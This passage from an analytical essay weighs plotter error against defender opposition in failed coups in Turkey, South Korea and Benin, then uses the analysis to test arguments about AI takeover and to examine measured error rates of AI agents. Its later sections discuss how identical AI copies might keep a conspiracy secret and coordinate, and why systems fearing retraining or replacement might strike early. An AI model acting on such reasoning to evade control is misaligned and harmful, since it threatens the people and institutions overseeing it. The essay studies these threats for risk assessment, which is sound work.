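The early start is harder to judge. If the plotters had waited until three, fewer people would have been awake to resist, but the police might have arrested the leaders at midnight. Since arrest was likely either way, moving early may have been a reasonable gamble. Imagining the coup without the warning, instead of without the early start, means assuming that nobody else would have talked, even though the conspiracy had spread widely through the army.

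The missed capture and the government's ability to mobilise people were probably both necessary for the coup to fail that night (moderate confidence). We have low confidence that the plotters would have lasted seven days even with Erdoğan in custody. Capturing him might therefore have brought them success by the Cline Center's definition but left them far from it by Powell and Thyne's.

### South Korea, December 2024

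President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about half past ten on the night of 3 December 2024, and soldiers and police went to the National Assembly. South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it. By one in the morning, 190 of the 300 members, including 18 from Yoon's own party, had reached the chamber, and all of them voted to end it. Yoon agreed to lift it about three and a half hours later.

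Powell and Thyne's definition excludes this case because Yoon was the sitting executive. The case resembles the self-coups that the Cline Center includes, with the president as the plotter. The defenders were the legislators, the crowd outside and, to some extent, the soldiers Yoon had sent.

Anyone who wants to blame Yoon's planning can point to several facts. Police let National Assembly members through the gates for part of the night. The first helicopters carrying special forces landed more than an hour after he had announced martial law on television, when many members were already on their way. Most of the army knew nothing beforehand and was unprepared. Yoon may have kept the plan secret because he feared a leak, as in Panama, but the delay after the announcement still looks careless.

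But the soldiers got into the building before the vote and still did not stop it. Parliamentary staff blocked corridors with furniture, and crowds slowed the troops outside. The head of the army's special forces testified that Yoon had ordered him to have the members dragged out, which Yoon denied. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders half-heartedly.

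If the troops had arrived an hour earlier, they might well have delayed the vote, because soldiers who would not drag elected politicians from their seats might have been willing to guard a locked door. But the members would not have gone home. They could have tried to meet somewhere else, and the crowd would have kept growing. To block the Assembly for days, Yoon would have needed troops willing to use much more force than they used that night. Imagining such troops goes well beyond correcting an error of timing, because it removes the soldiers' restraint, which was one of the defending side's main strengths.

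The failure therefore owed more to opposition than to error, but this conclusion deserves only moderate confidence. It is much less certain that the Assembly could have stopped Yoon within hours if the soldiers had arrived first. A coder who asked only why the vote took place at one in the morning would give Yoon's mistakes more weight than one who asked why he did not become a dictator.

### Benin, December 2025

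The failed coup in Benin on 7 December 2025 raises a further problem because the government had help from abroad. The government's supporters disagree about who saved it.

The fullest timeline comes from Colonel Dieudonné Djimon Tévoédjrè, commander of the Republican Guard, in an interview reported by Benin Web TV. At 2:10 a.m., two generals reported that armed men were attacking their homes, and he raised the highest alert. At about 5 a.m., rebels under Lieutenant-Colonel Pascal Tigri attacked President Patrice Talon's residence in Cotonou with armoured vehicles. The guard drove them off after 45 minutes of fighting. The rebels then went to the national television station, announced that they had removed Talon, and withdrew to the Togbin military base. Loyal troops surrounded the base, and a Nigerian aircraft struck the rebels late in the day.

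The best evidence for plotter error is that the rebels attacked the generals first, which gave the guard almost three hours to prepare. *Benin* (Ford, 2025) describes Tigri as a former member of Talon's protection detail, so he should also have known what he faced. But the attacks on the generals may have had a sensible purpose. *'Several' deaths in thwarted Benin coup* (Vanguard, 2025) reports that the rebels abducted the army chief of staff and another senior officer. It is not clear that going straight to the residence would have been better, because the rebels would have faced a less prepared guard but left the army's commanders free to organise a response.

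The rebels also seem to have expected more help than they got. Tévoédjrè told AFP that about 100 mutineers took part and that the wider army did not support them (*French special forces helped Benin after attempted coup*, 2025). Estimates range from about a dozen soldiers to the 100 to 200 reported in Benin Web TV's *Failed coup attempt in Benin*. Even 200 soldiers could not have held the country alone. Whether relying on others was an error depends on what Tigri had reason to believe about the rest of the army, and he has not been available to explain. In July 2026, the authorities were still circulating a list of wanted suspects (Tognon, *Bénin : la traque des suspects du putsch manqué se poursuit*, 2026).

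Obasi, in *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria*, calls Nigeria's intervention decisive and also credits ECOWAS, the bloc of West African states under whose authority Nigeria sent ground troops. *Benin’s failed coup*, a Modern Ghana article by a maintainer of the Colpus coup dataset, gives a reason why the intervention might have been decisive. The rebels had early successes, but once ECOWAS intervened, any officers who were still undecided concluded that the government would win. This is Singh's coordination game, with a foreign air force changing the officers' expectations.

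Talon gives a different account in Sahara Reporters' *President Talon Reveals How Benin Republic Foiled December 7 Coup* (2025), where he says that barracks across the country offered their help within minutes. He says the decision to ask for an air strike came around noon, when the rebels had shut themselves in at Togbin. His forces already had superiority, but the base is in a residential district, and Benin had no aircraft that could hit a few armoured vehicles without killing bystanders and soldiers who had not joined the revolt. AFP's *Benin president says bulk of military not behind failed coup* (2025) quotes him as saying that Nigeria carried out two strikes at Benin's request.

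The order of events helps decide between these accounts. If officers were waiting to see whether Nigeria would act, they should have sided with the government in the afternoon. Tévoédjrè says other units deployed throughout the day to retake points in Cotonou and the strikes came later. This favours Talon's version, but both men have an interest in presenting the army as loyal. An officer who telephoned at three in the morning may also have been waiting to hear who was winning.

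The Nigerian government claims a larger role for its aircraft. *Democracy Survives* (Oso, Nnorom and colleagues, 2025) quotes a presidential statement that President Bola Tinubu sent fighter jets to help dislodge the plotters from the television station and the camp. In Tévoédjrè's timeline, the rebels had left the television station well before the strikes. Nigeria has its own reason to claim credit. Obasi explains that Tinubu wanted to restore a regional standing that had suffered when he failed to reverse the 2023 coup in Niger.

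France's part was probably smaller. An aide to President Emmanuel Macron acknowledged that France had provided surveillance, observation and logistical support. Tévoédjrè said that French special forces came from Abidjan and helped clear the base after the Beninese army "had done the job". In the parliamentary question *Intervention française au Bénin*, the French deputy Saintoul complained that the government had not explicitly denied the presence of French troops and had told parliament nothing. The full extent of the operation is therefore uncertain, but no account suggests that the French arrived in time to defend the residence.

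Without the Nigerian strikes, the rebels would still have been surrounded in a base with their main objective lost. The attempt would probably still have failed, most likely after a longer siege or a bloodier assault. Confidence in this judgment is moderate, mainly because it is unclear whether loyal units would have stayed loyal through a second day without visible outside help.

Without the guard's stand at five in the morning, the result could easily have been different. Vanguard's *Why West African troops overturned Benin's coup but watched others succeed* (2025) suggests that the rebels' failure to capture Talon may have mattered most, because he could still ask Nigeria for help. In Niger, where the guard had turned on the president, ECOWAS threatened force but never used it. If Talon's guard had done the same, Nigeria might not have sent its aircraft. The foreign help thus depended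 partly on the local defence, so it would be misleading to assign each a separate percentage of the credit.

There is strong evidence that Benin's own troops defeated the attempt to seize the president. The warning that the rebels gave the guard may also have been necessary for that defeat, but nobody can say with much confidence how an unprepared guard would have fared. If investigators ever obtain Tigri's account, it could more easily change the conclusion about the rebels' error than the conclusion about the troops' opposition.

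### Where ordinary judgement is good enough

A sceptic might reply that people successfully sort causes every day. Juries decide who caused a collision, and engineers find out why a bridge fell, without calculating Shapley values. On this view, philosophers have made a practical question look impossible to answer by asking for more precision than anyone needs.

The sceptic is right about many cases. Timing often settles the cause, because an event cannot cause something that has already happened. For example, the ECOWAS ground troops who moved into the Togbin base after its recapture did not defeat that morning's attack on Talon's residence. Ordinary judgement also works well when only one candidate cause is unusual. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that people treat the abnormal condition as the cause and the normal ones as background, which is why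 investigators blame a fire on a dropped cigarette and not on the oxygen in the room. Likewise, if a coup's only commander slept through it, its failure would be easy to attribute to that error.

It is hard to attribute a coup's failure to one side when both sides departed from the normal, or when nobody agrees on what is normal. Erdoğan's escape by minutes and the crowds that answered his appeal were both unusual. Most people know how a careful driver behaves, but there is no accepted standard for how well an ordinary presidential guard fights or how many mistakes an ordinary conspiracy makes.

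The practical purpose of an inquiry can provide a standard for choosing which cause to emphasize. An official inquiry into an attack on a palace may reasonably concentrate on the guard, because the government can improve the guard but cannot make its enemies more careless. The inquiry can reach a sound conclusion about what to fix without deciding whether a better plan would have succeeded.

The difficulty returns when someone counts these verdicts. An inquiry's finding that the guard saved the president and a historian's finding that the rebels were late may both be correct, but the inquiry takes the plotters' conduct as given and the historian takes the government's. A percentage calculated from a hundred such verdicts would have no clear meaning. If every coder asked only whether the coup would have succeeded without the error, the percentage would be meaningful. Even then, the defender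 would not have caused all the other failures, and would have helped cause many of the failures attributed to error.

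## Two opposite arguments about AI that rest on coup failures

Anyone judging whether an AI system could seize power would still be tempted to use such a percentage, because there are no past AI takeovers to count. In an error-rate argument, someone infers the chance of an AI seizing power from how often plotters or AI systems make mistakes. Two such arguments start from much the same view of failed coups but reach opposite conclusions.

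The reassuring argument goes like this:

1. Attempts to seize power usually fail, mostly because the plotters make mistakes.
2. AI systems make mistakes too.
3. A takeover would need many steps, and a mistake at any of them could ruin it.
4. Therefore an AI system that tried to seize power would probably fail.

The alarming argument goes like this:

1. Coups fail mostly because human plotters slip up, leak their plans and mistrust one another.
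2. AI systems would have fewer of these problems.
3. Without these problems, most of the coups that failed would have succeeded.
4. Therefore AI systems would succeed more often than human plotters.

Both arguments also need three assumptions. The first is that the share of failures due to error depends only on the plotters, so it would stay the same against a different defender. The second is that human errors and AI errors are similar enough that we can learn about one from the other. The third is that the defender an AI system would face resembles the governments that human plotters faced.

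### Who has argued them

Both arguments are reconstructions. Several writers have argued for parts of them, but usually without relying on the record of failed coups. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) looked for reference classes, meaning groups of past events similar enough to suggest a starting probability. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of tasks that people can.) The six classes did not include coups. They were the rise of more intelligent species, known extinction risks, the power of governments and corporations, earlier inventions, existing AI systems and defective products. Estimates of how much of humanity's resources AI would come to control ranged from 5% to 60%, depending on how one combined and interpreted the classes. A success rate for coups would not be easy to compare with these estimates, because it gives the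 chance that an attempt succeeds and leaves out how likely an attempt is.

The closest match to the reassuring argument comes from titotal, the pen name of a computational physicist. In the discussion under the essay *The first AGI will be a buggy mess*, titotal argued that a plan to take over the world would have many steps and depend on unpredictable people. It would also include tasks that no AI system could have practised, because "there is no training set for 'running a secret globe-spanning conspiracy'". This covers the second and third premises. The evidence titotal gives for them is that all complex software has bugs and that clever people often hold foolish beliefs. The premise about coups is not part of titotal's argument.

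The economist Robin Hanson mentions coups in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), but he bases his reassuring conclusion on the strength of defenders rather than on plotters' mistakes. He writes that firms and governments already face the danger that managers or generals will stop answering to their owners, and that the usual methods of preventing this mostly seem to work. He sees no reason to worry more about losing an army to an AI than to a group of humans.

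Lukas Finnveden, an AI risk researcher, has made the alarming argument that AI systems could form much larger conspiracies than humans can because they are far more alike. A human conspiracy of thousands will probably include somebody who causes trouble, whereas thousands of AI workers might all be copies of a few models.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, is mainly about people who use AI to seize power. It describes three dangers: AI workers loyal to a single leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having sole access to the most powerful systems. *AI-enabled coups*, a post announcing the report, says the threat is similar to that of an AI system taking power for itself. Much of the argument concerns the people who can stop a coup, so it supports the alarming conclusion but not the claim that most coups fail through error.

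### Whether most failures were errors

About half of all coup attempts succeed, so the reassuring argument's first premise is wrong about how often coups fail. Failures are a clear majority only if one also counts conspiracies.

Human plotters also make mistakes and have plans with many steps, yet they often win. The second and third premises therefore cannot show that an AI takeover attempt would probably fail. The argument needs another premise, either that AI systems make worse mistakes than human plotters do or that an AI takeover would be much harder than a coup.

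An AI takeover might well be harder than a coup. A colonel who captures the president usually inherits ministries, police and tax offices, whose staff may go on working for whoever is in charge. An AI system would have to persuade those people to obey it or find a way to do without them. If it needed new weapons or factories, it would also have to build them, which takes even experienced manufacturers a long time. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production. These are good reasons to doubt that a takeover would be easy, but they have nothing to do with how often plotters err.

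Neither argument is supported by good evidence that plotters' errors cause most coup failures, because the coup datasets do not record causes. START's data on terrorist plots are hard to interpret, but they suggest that errors do not cause most failures of those plots, so a careful count might not show that errors cause most coup failures either.

The alarming argument attributes a larger share of coup failures to human weakness by counting leaks and mistrust along with ordinary mistakes. But the defender helps cause leaks and mistrust, so part of that share is due to the defender.

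Even an accurate share would apply only to the plotters and governments in the data, as the slip model showed.

### Taking the errors out

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all coup attempts fail and that coders attribute 60% of the failures to error. Out of 100 attempts, 50 succeed, 30 fail through error and 20 fail through opposition. Someone making the alarming argument might count the 30 failures through error as successes and conclude that plotters who made no errors would succeed 80 times out of 100.

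This assumes that nothing else would have stopped any of those 30 attempts. If opposition would have stopped 40% of them, 12 would still fail and 18 would succeed. The success rate would rise to 68%, so the simple deletion overstates the gain by two thirds (30 points instead of 18).

More generally, if a share *h* of the rescued attempts would fail later anyway:

Success rate = 50% + 30% × (1 − *h*).

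This gives 80% if *h* is zero and 50% if *h* is one. An analyst can't work out *h* from the tally of causes, which is the problem of competing risks again, but could guess it from the 70 attempts that had no fatal error. Opposition defeated 20 of those, or about 29%, which would make the success rate 71%. Setting *h* at 40% instead assumes that the rescued attempts would do somewhat worse than the rest, perhaps because plotters who blunder also tend to command fewer troops.

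So far the government has stayed the same. In the last two rows of the table, which are also invented, it changes.

| | Successes among the 50 that succeeded | Successes among the 30 that failed through error | Successes among the 20 that failed through opposition | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human plotters | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| No errors, no later opposition | 50 | 30 | 0 | 80% |
| No errors, 40% of rescued attempts defeated | 50 | 18 | 0 | 68% |
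| No errors, stronger defender | 30 | 12 | 0 | 42% |
| No errors, weaker defender | 50 | 24 | 10 | 84% |

A change in the defender can matter more than removing every mistake the plotters make. Plotters who make no mistakes do worse against the stronger defender than the original plotters did with all their errors. Against the weaker defender, they do better than expected from simply deleting the errors, because they also win some of the attempts that opposition had defeated.

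The same example counts against the reassuring argument. Suppose AI plotters made fatal errors at twice the human rate. In the original example, 70% of attempts avoided a fatal error. If errors occur independently and at random, doubling the rate would reduce this to 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. If opposition then defeated the same proportion of the remaining attempts as before, the plotters would still succeed in 0.49 × 50/70 = 35% of all attempts.

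### Whether AI errors resemble human ones

Finnveden's point about similarity is the best support for the claim that AI plotters would have fewer leaks. Suppose each independent member of a conspiracy has a 1% chance of giving it away. A conspiracy of 100 such members would stay secret about 37% of the time (0.99^100), and one of five would stay secret about 95% of the time. If all the copies of a model would make the same choice, they count as one member in this calculation, however many there are.

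He also explains that AI systems are likely to be so similar because a company can copy software exactly, whereas every human brain grows separately. Training a capable model is also expensive, so companies have good reason to train a few and use them everywhere.

Similarity should also help prevent coordination failure. In Singh's theory, an officer hesitates because he does not know what the other officers will do, but a copy of an AI has a much better idea of what another copy will do.

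But similarity between copies has drawbacks for a plotter. If a model misjudges the defender, all its copies will probably misjudge it in the same way. Anyone who discovers what one copy is planning has learned a good deal about the others. Copies also create many chances for a leak, even if they count as a single member. If a model gave the plot away in one conversation in a thousand (another invented figure), there would be a 63% chance of at least one leak in 1,000 independent conversations.

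Models from different companies would have less in common. Finnveden thinks that if misaligned AI systems (systems with aims their developers did not intend) ran the work at a handful of companies, they would more likely than not make a deal with one another, since negotiations between a few human factions often succeed. One group of AI systems might instead make a deal with humans and expose the rest. He hopes that people would reward that group, but doubts that they would know whom to believe if several systems accused each other. Hanson considers it implausible that all advanced AI systems would naturally combine into one. The evidence does not settle whether they would cooperate, because that depends on how many developers remain and how differently they train their models.

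AI plotters would not sleep through a telephone call, but they could also make mistakes that human plotters seldom make, such as failing badly at a task unlike any in their training. titotal argues that nobody will debug the geopolitical judgement of a system built to make paperclips. Critics in the same discussion replied that a generally intelligent system would notice what it did not know and learn it, as capable people do.

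In the invented example, suppose that these unfamiliar errors ruined a quarter of the AI attempts that would otherwise succeed. The success rate would fall from 68% to 51%, almost the same as the human plotters' original rate. The alarming argument therefore requires evidence that AI systems would avoid human errors without making others in their place.

### Whether the defender stays the same

According to Forethought, staging a coup today means convincing human soldiers to cooperate. Mature democracies seldom face military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If armies replaced soldiers with robots that obeyed one person, that person would no longer have to convince anyone. In Seoul in December 2024, soldiers and police acted half-heartedly, which helped the National Assembly vote down martial law, but robots built to obey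 the president might have cleared the chamber.

Forethought doubts that a plotter would need to control a whole automated army. Some coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. An attacker with much better hacking skills than everyone else might also seize some military systems and disable others.

In this scenario the plotters may make as many mistakes as before. A general with a robot army could still broadcast a garbled message or forget to arrest the prime minister. He is more likely to succeed anyway because fewer people are able to refuse his orders. The weaker defender in the table represents this possibility.

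AI could also strengthen the defender. Hanson expects many competing suppliers to offer AI systems of similar ability. People would then have their own AI advisers, and any system that turned on its owners would face rivals. A government with good AI tools might notice a plot sooner and respond faster, so mistakes that were once harmless to plotters could defeat them. The reassuring argument would then be right that plots fail, but the reason would be the defender's strength.

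Forethought agrees that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had access to the same capabilities. But it expects rising costs, automated AI research and government centralisation to leave only a few leading projects, with a few people in charge of each. Hanson instead expects AI to improve gradually across many firms, as other technologies have. If Forethought's prediction seems more likely, there is more reason to worry about a weak defender, however often plotters made errors in past coups.

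Hanson's trust in the usual methods also depends on who carries them out. Many of these methods rely on people who can refuse an order, warn a colleague or resign. If AI systems take over those jobs, the methods' past success is weaker evidence that they will keep working. Forethought recommends replacements, such as buying military AI from several independent suppliers, auditing systems for hidden loyalties and preventing any one person from directing enough of them to stage a coup. Using several suppliers resembles counterbalancing, which De Bruin found makes coups less likely to succeed.

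An analogy from the board game Go supports the reassuring side. A weaker Go player can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap. *Why I don't believe in doom* argues that even a godlike player could not beat AlphaZero, a very strong Go program, after giving it a 20-stone handicap. Similarly, an AI system could make no mistakes and still lose because humans started with the armies, factories and power stations. But humans, unlike the Go player, may hand over more and more of their starting advantages as they automate the work.

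### When a first attempt would come

A weak AI system might attack long before it could win. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, titotal (2024) uses a simple model to explain why. A thousand hostile AI systems each estimate how many years of preparation they need for an 80% chance of victory. The right answer is ten years, and the estimates average ten with a standard deviation of two. The system with the lowest estimate attacks first, typically after about 3.8 years. With ten systems, the first attack usually comes after about 7.5 years.

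Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, so each system has a one in two chance of waiting long enough. The chance that all of them do is 12.5% for three systems and about 0.1% for ten. titotal calls the resulting failed attacks "warning shots" because they would alert people to the danger before a more capable system was ready.

In another version of the model, new systems appear over five years. The preparation they need falls from ten years to one, and their estimates become more accurate. The median first attack comes after 1.7 years, from a system that is far too confident.

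These results depend on the systems making independent estimates. If all thousand were copies of one model and shared a single estimate, there would be an even chance that none attacked too soon. The similarity that Finnveden expects would therefore remove much of the protection that titotal expects overconfident systems to provide. titotal predicts a chaotic mix of AI systems trained in very different ways, which would make early attacks more likely.

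An early attack may also succeed. A system that attacks a year before reaching an 80% chance of victory might still have better odds than most human plotters have.

Suppose the systems were more cautious and each waited four years beyond its estimate as a safety margin. Each would then have only a 2.3% chance of attacking before the ten-year mark. With ten independent systems, the chance that at least one attacked early would be about 21%, and with a thousand, an early attack would be almost certain.

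Waiting is also risky for an AI system, because its developers might discover the plot, retrain the system or replace it, and a rival with different goals might act first. In the earlier calculation, an officer who expected to lose his post if he stayed loyal would accept worse odds, and an AI system that expected its developers to replace it could have the same reason to accept them. titotal adds that one failed attack might lead the remaining systems to rush their own attacks before the authorities tightened security.

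titotal's critics think that few systems will be both foolish enough to attack early and capable enough to try. In the discussion of *The first AGI will be a buggy mess*, one notes that Go programs went from beating good players to clearly surpassing the best in a few months. Another says that a system aware of its weaknesses would avoid plans that depended on them. titotal replies that a Go program can improve by playing against itself, whereas taking over the world is more like driving a car, where rare events have kept progress slow. Both comparisons are speculative, but the critics are right that the gap matters. If systems pass quickly from being unable to attack to being able to win, there may be no warning shot.

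titotal's own results show when patience would pay. In a version that lasts 50 years, the necessary preparation falls from 100 years to one. The early systems are still preparing when later and more accurate ones overtake them, and the first attack comes from a system that is ready. When the initial requirement is 70 years instead of 100, the first attack is premature again. titotal also accepts that the argument fails if AI improves so fast that a harmless system becomes an unbeatable one almost at once.

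Early failures by AI systems to seize power would be a biased sample, because the first attempts would come disproportionately from systems that misjudged their chances, much as the plotters who attack a strong government tend to be overconfident. A series of clumsy failures would therefore be poor evidence that a patient system would also fail. The absence of attempts would not show that AI systems were harmless either, since a patient system would look harmless until it acted.

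### What each side can still say

The better case for the reassuring view is that an AI takeover would be harder than a coup, some systems would probably try too soon, and people would respond to the first serious attempt. titotal expects several failed attacks to lead to strict regulation or even a ban on advanced AI. This case does not need the claim about failed coups. It relies on defenders learning from failed attacks, and it allows for AI systems that make fewer mistakes than humans.

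One objection is that the defender has to win every time. In the example above, error-prone AI plotters had a 35% chance of success, so the chance that at least one of three independent attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.65³ ≈ 73%.

The reply is that the attempts would not be independent, because people would learn from each one. If every failure halved the next attempt's chance of success, the chance that at least one of the first three succeeded would be 51%, and it would never rise above about 55% however many followed. If the first failure led people to shut down every system that might try again, the overall chance would stay at 35%. The reassuring view is much stronger if the first attempt is weak and people respond quickly. A weak first attack might instead persuade people that there was little to fear, though titotal considers this a danger mainly when such attacks are rare.

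Those who hold the alarming view can also give up their claim about coups and accept that opposition defeats many attempts. They can argue that automation would weaken this opposition because it consists largely of people refusing to cooperate. They can add that a secret would be easier to keep among a few similar models than among a large group of officers. Neither argument requires AI systems to be free of errors or depends on what share of past coups failed because of plotters' errors.

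This version is more convincing than the original, but it depends on choices people have not yet made. If governments keep humans in the posts where a refusal can stop a coup, or divide those posts among AI systems from unrelated developers, some of the opposition that human plotters faced will remain. If they fill those posts with copies of one model, a single flaw or hidden loyalty could remove much of the opposition at once.

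## What measured error rates of AI agents show

Researchers can observe AI mistakes directly, so they may not need coup records to estimate how often an AI system's plans would go wrong. Most of the evidence concerns AI agents, which are language models that work through a task on their own with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Agents leave complete logs, and researchers can run the same task many times, which historians cannot do with a coup. The measurements settle some questions that coup records leave open, but the best-known measurements come from tests in which nobody was trying to stop the agent.

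### From single steps to whole tasks

The simplest way to turn an error rate into a chance of success is to multiply. If a task has *N* necessary steps and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others:

P(all steps correct) = *p*^*N*.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that if an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of a perfect run falls below one half at 69 steps. At 300 steps it is about 5%. This arithmetic makes the reassuring argument persuasive, since a takeover would surely need more than 300 steps.

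Under the formula, every wrong step ends the task. This is the slip model with *q*, the chance that a slip is fatal, set to 1. If only one wrong step in five were fatal, the same agent would finish a 69-step task 87% of the time.

Wang and colleagues use a small model with illustrative numbers to show how much recovery matters. At each step, an agent that is on track has a 3% chance of going off track, and one that is off track has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If the agent can never get back on track, it has about a 10% chance of surviving 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step it is off track, that rises to about 60%, because it is five times as likely to recover as to fail and only about one slip in six leads to permanent failure.

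They also cite a system that completed a million-step task by dividing it into small parts, checking each part for errors and choosing answers by vote. An agent that got each step right 99.999% of the time but could not recover from errors would have had about a 1 in 22,000 chance of finishing. But the method needs a way to tell right steps from wrong ones, and it is hard to see what would provide that in a secret plan that depends on how people react.

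Errors also tend to follow earlier errors. In one experiment that Wang and colleagues describe, researchers gave models the knowledge and the plan they needed, then put wrong answers into the record of the models' earlier work, and the models became less accurate. In older data on a coding agent built on GPT-4, 90.5% of edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% eventually succeeded after a failed edit. The coding data are weaker evidence that one error causes another, because a hard task can cause both the first failure and the later ones.

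Dependence between errors can make *p*^*N* too optimistic or too pessimistic. If errors are rare at first but one leads to others, long tasks go worse than the average error rate suggests. If errors cluster in a few bad runs, more of the other runs have none, and *p*^*N* is too pessimistic. This happened with the careful and careless plotters in the slip model.

### What went wrong in 95 failed runs

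Wang and colleagues also tried to find out where failures begin. They took 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems from two public collections. Claude, an AI model, read each run's log in full and recorded where the first harmful error entered, whether anything in the log contradicted it, and what the agents did about it.

Errors entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. A problem was flagged in 29 runs, but no response fully corrected it, usually because the agents changed their next action while keeping the mistaken belief behind it.

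These findings about error are more detailed than those in any coup dataset, but they have some of the same weaknesses. The sample includes only failures, so it cannot show whether agents ignored contrary evidence less often when they succeeded. The study reports no measure of agreement between human coders. In 88 runs, the researchers could compare the step where Claude placed the start of the error with the step that human labellers had called decisive. The two matched in 40 runs, and Claude's was earlier in 37 and later in 11. Some disagreement is expected, because the labellers applied a but-for test and Claude looked for the earliest harmful error.

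In at least 26 runs, a second, causally independent error also contributed to the failure. Correcting only one error might therefore not have prevented the failure, as with the general's refusal and the guard's rescue in Haiti.

The researchers also found a case of misplaced blame. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the agent directing the others, which crashed the run. In 25 of these, the test software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human labelers blamed the directing agent in four of the 25 and another agent in 21. An agent may well have made a serious mistake before the crash, but counting the labels would attribute all 25 failures to agents and none to the filter. A coder who attributes a failed coup to the plotters' bungling and overlooks the guard makes a similar mistake, although the filter, unlike a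 guard, was screening text and had no stake in whether the task succeeded.

### The half-life debate

Researchers can measure how success falls as tasks get longer instead of counting errors. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives agents software and research tasks and records how long each takes a skilled human. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds half the time.

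Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of these results. He suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of human work is the same however far it has got. Its time horizon *T* is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance, and its chance of success on a task of length *t* is:

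P(success) = 0.5^(*t*/*T*).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. By the same arithmetic as the 69-step result, it would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks up to about one seventieth as long as its horizon, or 52 seconds.

Ord found that the model fitted the data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. He took this as a sign that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. Humans did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicted. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks.

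Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to rise or fall. In terms of the time horizon:

P(success) = 0.5^((*t*/*T*)^κ).

If κ is 1, this is Ord's formula. The hazard falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Larger models had longer horizons but not clearly lower κ. The table applies the formula to agents that all have a one-hour horizon.

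| Length of task | κ = 1 (constant hazard) | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

For a plan ten times as long as the agent's horizon, the chance of success differs about sixtyfold between the first two columns. An estimate of an AI system's chance of completing a very long plan therefore depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve, and there are few data on plans that long.

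Hamilton's analysis persuaded Ord, who withdrew the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and concluded that agents' hazard rates systematically fall. METR's curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve, but the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at one twentieth of the length that METR's does, and Ord called such high-reliability horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton also warned that estimating two related quantities from limited data could easily produce overfitting.

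### What repeated runs add

Another problem is that METR's curve compares different tasks of different lengths and does not follow one task from beginning to end. A falling curve of failures may therefore reflect differences between tasks, a possibility Ord mentioned in a footnote in 2025. More data of the same kind would not solve this problem.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all tasks are hard for an agent and half are easy, whatever their length. The agent's half-life is 15 minutes on hard tasks and four hours on easy ones, and the hazard stays constant within each task. The agent would succeed on 45% of one-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks. Someone who read these figures as a survival curve would conclude that 55% of attempts fail in the first hour, but only 21% of the survivors fail in the second. The hazard seems to fall because the agent rarely succeeds on hard tasks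 of either length, so most of its successes are on easy ones.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a fitted κ is only a lower bound on *k*, which describes how the hazard changes within a task. Hamilton's κ of 0.6 could come from a hazard that falls within each task (*k* = 0.6), stays constant (*k* = 1) or rises steeply (*k* = 2), depending on how much tasks differ in difficulty. When Zhao simulated agents with a constant hazard on tasks of mixed difficulty, the Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53.

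Running each task more than once provides the missing information. In the invented example, an agent's chance of succeeding twice at the same one-hour task, averaged over hard and easy tasks, is 36%, the same as its success rate on two-hour tasks. A constant hazard would produce this match, because doing an hour's work twice would be as risky as doing two hours' work once. If the hazard rose within a task, the second hour would be riskier than the first, so two one-hour runs would be safer than one two-hour run. If the hazard fell, the two one-hour runs would be riskier.

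Zhao's proof makes this exact. Let *Z* be the difficulty of a task, with any distribution across tasks. The chance of succeeding once at a task of length *t* is:

e^(−*Zt*^*k*).

The chance of succeeding twice, if the runs are independent, is the square of that:

e^(−2*Zt*^*k*) = e^(−*Z*(2^(1/*k*)*t*)^*k*).

The right-hand side is the chance of succeeding once at an equally difficult task that is 2^(1/*k*) times as long. This also holds after averaging over all tasks, provided the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. Researchers can therefore plot the rates of single and double success against task length and measure the stretch factor, which is how many times longer tasks are on the single-success curve at the same success rate. A factor of 2 means a constant hazard, a factor above 2 means a falling hazard, and a factor below 2 means a rising hazard.

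Zhao applied the method to two public releases of METR's data, with 41,629 and 24,008 runs. No model's 95% interval for the stretch factor lay entirely above 2, so repeated runs provide no evidence that hazards fall within tasks. When Zhao compared only runs launched at different times, the interval lay entirely below 2 for all five of the most capable models in the older release, and for three of the five leading models in the newer release for which the comparison was possible. Another analysis of the same data, which Zhao cites, similarly found that the horizon for succeeding four times in a row was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

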